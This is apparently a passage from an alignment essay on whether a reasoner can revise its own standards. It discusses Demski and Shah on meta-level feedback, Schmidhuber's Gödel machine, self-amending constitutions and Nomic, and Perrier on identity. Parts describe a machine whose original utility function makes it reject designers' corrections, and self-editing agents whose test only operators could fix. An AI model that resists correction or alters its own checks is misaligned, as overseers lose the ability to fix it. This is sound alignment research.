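Elga's argument also leaves room for revision, because it applies to a complete rule, which specifies a response to every possible course of experience. Suppose a reasoner's rule is to compromise with equally good judges until 1,000 checked cases show that stubbornness works better, and to be stubborn from then on. A reasoner that follows this rule may eventually abandon compromise, but the rule never requires two responses at once. Every standard the reasoner uses can be replaceable, even though the complete rule that governs the replacements stays the same.

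### Whether people can judge at high levels

In the discussion below *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that Demski's design relies on good feedback at high meta-levels, where people often miss points that would be obvious in a concrete case. Most people would find it much harder to say how a reasoner should weigh criticisms of the way it interprets corrections than to say whether a photograph shows a cat.

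Demski replies that the system must be able to use such feedback but doesn't need it. Some lessons, such as a warning against manipulating people, apply at every level, so feedback on a few levels can guide the rest. Shah asks whether a system with five levels would then be enough if people couldn't judge the sixth. Demski answers that the system should try to work out what people would say about the sixth level if they had better working memories. The highest judgements would then depend on the system's own extrapolation, which is hardest to check at those levels.

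Shah also poses a dilemma about the order of feedback. If the order matters, bad early feedback may permanently distort how the system interprets everything later. If it doesn't matter, the system can't use early feedback to improve its interpretation of later feedback. Demski proposes restarting the process whenever new feedback arrives. The system would first interpret all the feedback literally, then use the result to interpret all of it again, and so on. Demski accepts that frequent restarts would be impractical, and Shah and Demski didn't agree on whether the proposal fully escapes the dilemma.

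Shah doubts that designers need a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems. They could train a system to act only in approved situations and fall back on a safe default elsewhere, then approve more situations as they learned more. Demski expects any fixed way of interpreting feedback to fail eventually. Many systems, for instance, are built on the assumption that people choose better options more often. A system that relied entirely on this assumption would treat the most common choice as the best, so if most people mistook a fox for a dog, it would learn their mistake. Shah agrees that designers would have to update the assumption as systems became more capable. Both expect standards to change, but Shah is content for people to change them between one system and the next.

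Keeping the meta-level fixed also makes a system easier to analyse. A designer could avoid some of the difficulties of the tiling problem by using a learning algorithm that never rewrites itself but can still produce a very capable reasoner. Any proof would then concern one algorithm instead of an endless series of successors. But the designer would still have to examine what the algorithm had learned, because a learned part might itself tend to change the system in other ways.

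### A machine that can rewrite its own goal

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, can in principle rewrite any part of its software, including its standard for approving rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, program, environment and utility function, which scores outcomes, for example by total future reward. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs.

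1. The searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite is worthwhile.
2. The proof must show that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
3. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. This can replace the part that acts, the searcher or the utility function itself.

The comparison in step 2 stops the machine from accepting a small improvement that would prevent a larger one, because the value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding the larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal by its current utility function, provided the axioms are right.

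Suppose a machine's utility function counts correctly labelled photographs. A new function that counted every label as correct would be easy to satisfy, but a machine that used it would have no reason to label carefully. The change would score as a loss under the current function, so a machine with correct axioms wouldn't make it. It could adopt an equivalent function that was faster to compute, and it might even adopt a different one if someone offered enough correct labels in return. But it would never adopt a new function merely because the old one measured the wrong thing.

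The machine can rewrite any part of its program, including its utility function, but the original utility function determines which replacements it accepts. A designer's mistake in that function will persist unless the function already gives the machine a reason to accept the designer's corrections. The machine also ignores changes it can't prove are improvements, and it faces the tiling problem when a successor will rely on its own proofs.

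### Amending the amendment clause

The same question arises for constitutions, because a constitution's amendment clause is part of the constitution. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that such a clause can't validly amend itself. Suppose clause A allows amendments only by a two-thirds vote, and the legislature uses it to replace A with clause B, which requires three quarters. B gets its validity from A, but the two clauses conflict over an amendment that wins 70% of the vote. Ross held that no valid inference can have a conclusion that contradicts its premise.

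Ross's solution was an unwritten rule above the clause: obey the authority that the clause sets up until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody can amend this higher rule. Like the complete rules in Elga's argument, it stays fixed while everything it governs can change.

Peter Suber disagrees in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). Legislatures and voters have used amendment clauses to amend those same clauses. Suber argues that the new clause is valid if the people and officials who live under it accept it, whether or not anyone can deduce it from the old one. Dating the clauses removes the direct contradiction, since the old clause governs votes before the change and the new one governs votes after it. But dating doesn't explain where the new clause gets its authority, which Suber attributes to acceptance. Acceptance is a less convincing basis for a single reasoner's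 standards, because a reasoner whose standards were valid whenever it accepted them could never be mistaken about them.

Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Some of the starting rules are "immutable", but the players can make one of them mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend it. A designer could similarly require much more evidence for changing a reasoner's standard than for changing one of its labels. It would then take a long record of errors, rather than one misleading complaint, to overturn the standard. This protection would last only as long as the rule requiring the extra evidence, and Nomic's players can change the equivalent rule in their game.

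### Being able to revise a standard and having to

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that every modification must leave something unmodified, or there would be no fact about which system had changed. Let U be the operation that updates a system and Π the operation that picks out whatever makes it the same system. The update preserves that feature if UΠ = ΠU, meaning the order of the two operations makes no difference. Perrier concludes that a system that can rewrite even its criteria for being the same system may have no lasting identity.

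The argument requires something to stay fixed during each change, but not the same thing every time. For example, two programs that label photographs could take turns rewriting each other. The first stays fixed while it rewrites the second, and then the second stays fixed while it rewrites the first. After both rewrites, neither program has its original code. People may disagree about whether this is still the same system, but the programs may label photographs better than before.

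A reasoner can't be required to approve every standard before using it. To approve the first standard it would need a second, which would need approval by a third, and so on, so it would never get to an ordinary task such as labelling a photograph. At any moment, then, it relies on some standard that it isn't examining. It can still examine that standard later, so the regress doesn't make any standard permanently exempt from examination.

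Demski's argument gives a designer reason to make every standard correctable, but it doesn't imply that a reasoner should change a standard whenever someone criticises it. Critics can be as mistaken as the standard, and a reasoner that always gave way to criticism would have the same weakness as an agent whose assessor has a veto.

Someone other than the reasoner can also revise the standard. The people who ran the self-editing agents could correct the test even though the agents couldn't. Neither Lewis nor Elga rules this out, because people outside the system judge it by their own methods rather than the system's. But they have to notice that the standard is wrong, and Shah's doubts about how well people judge at high meta-levels apply to them too.
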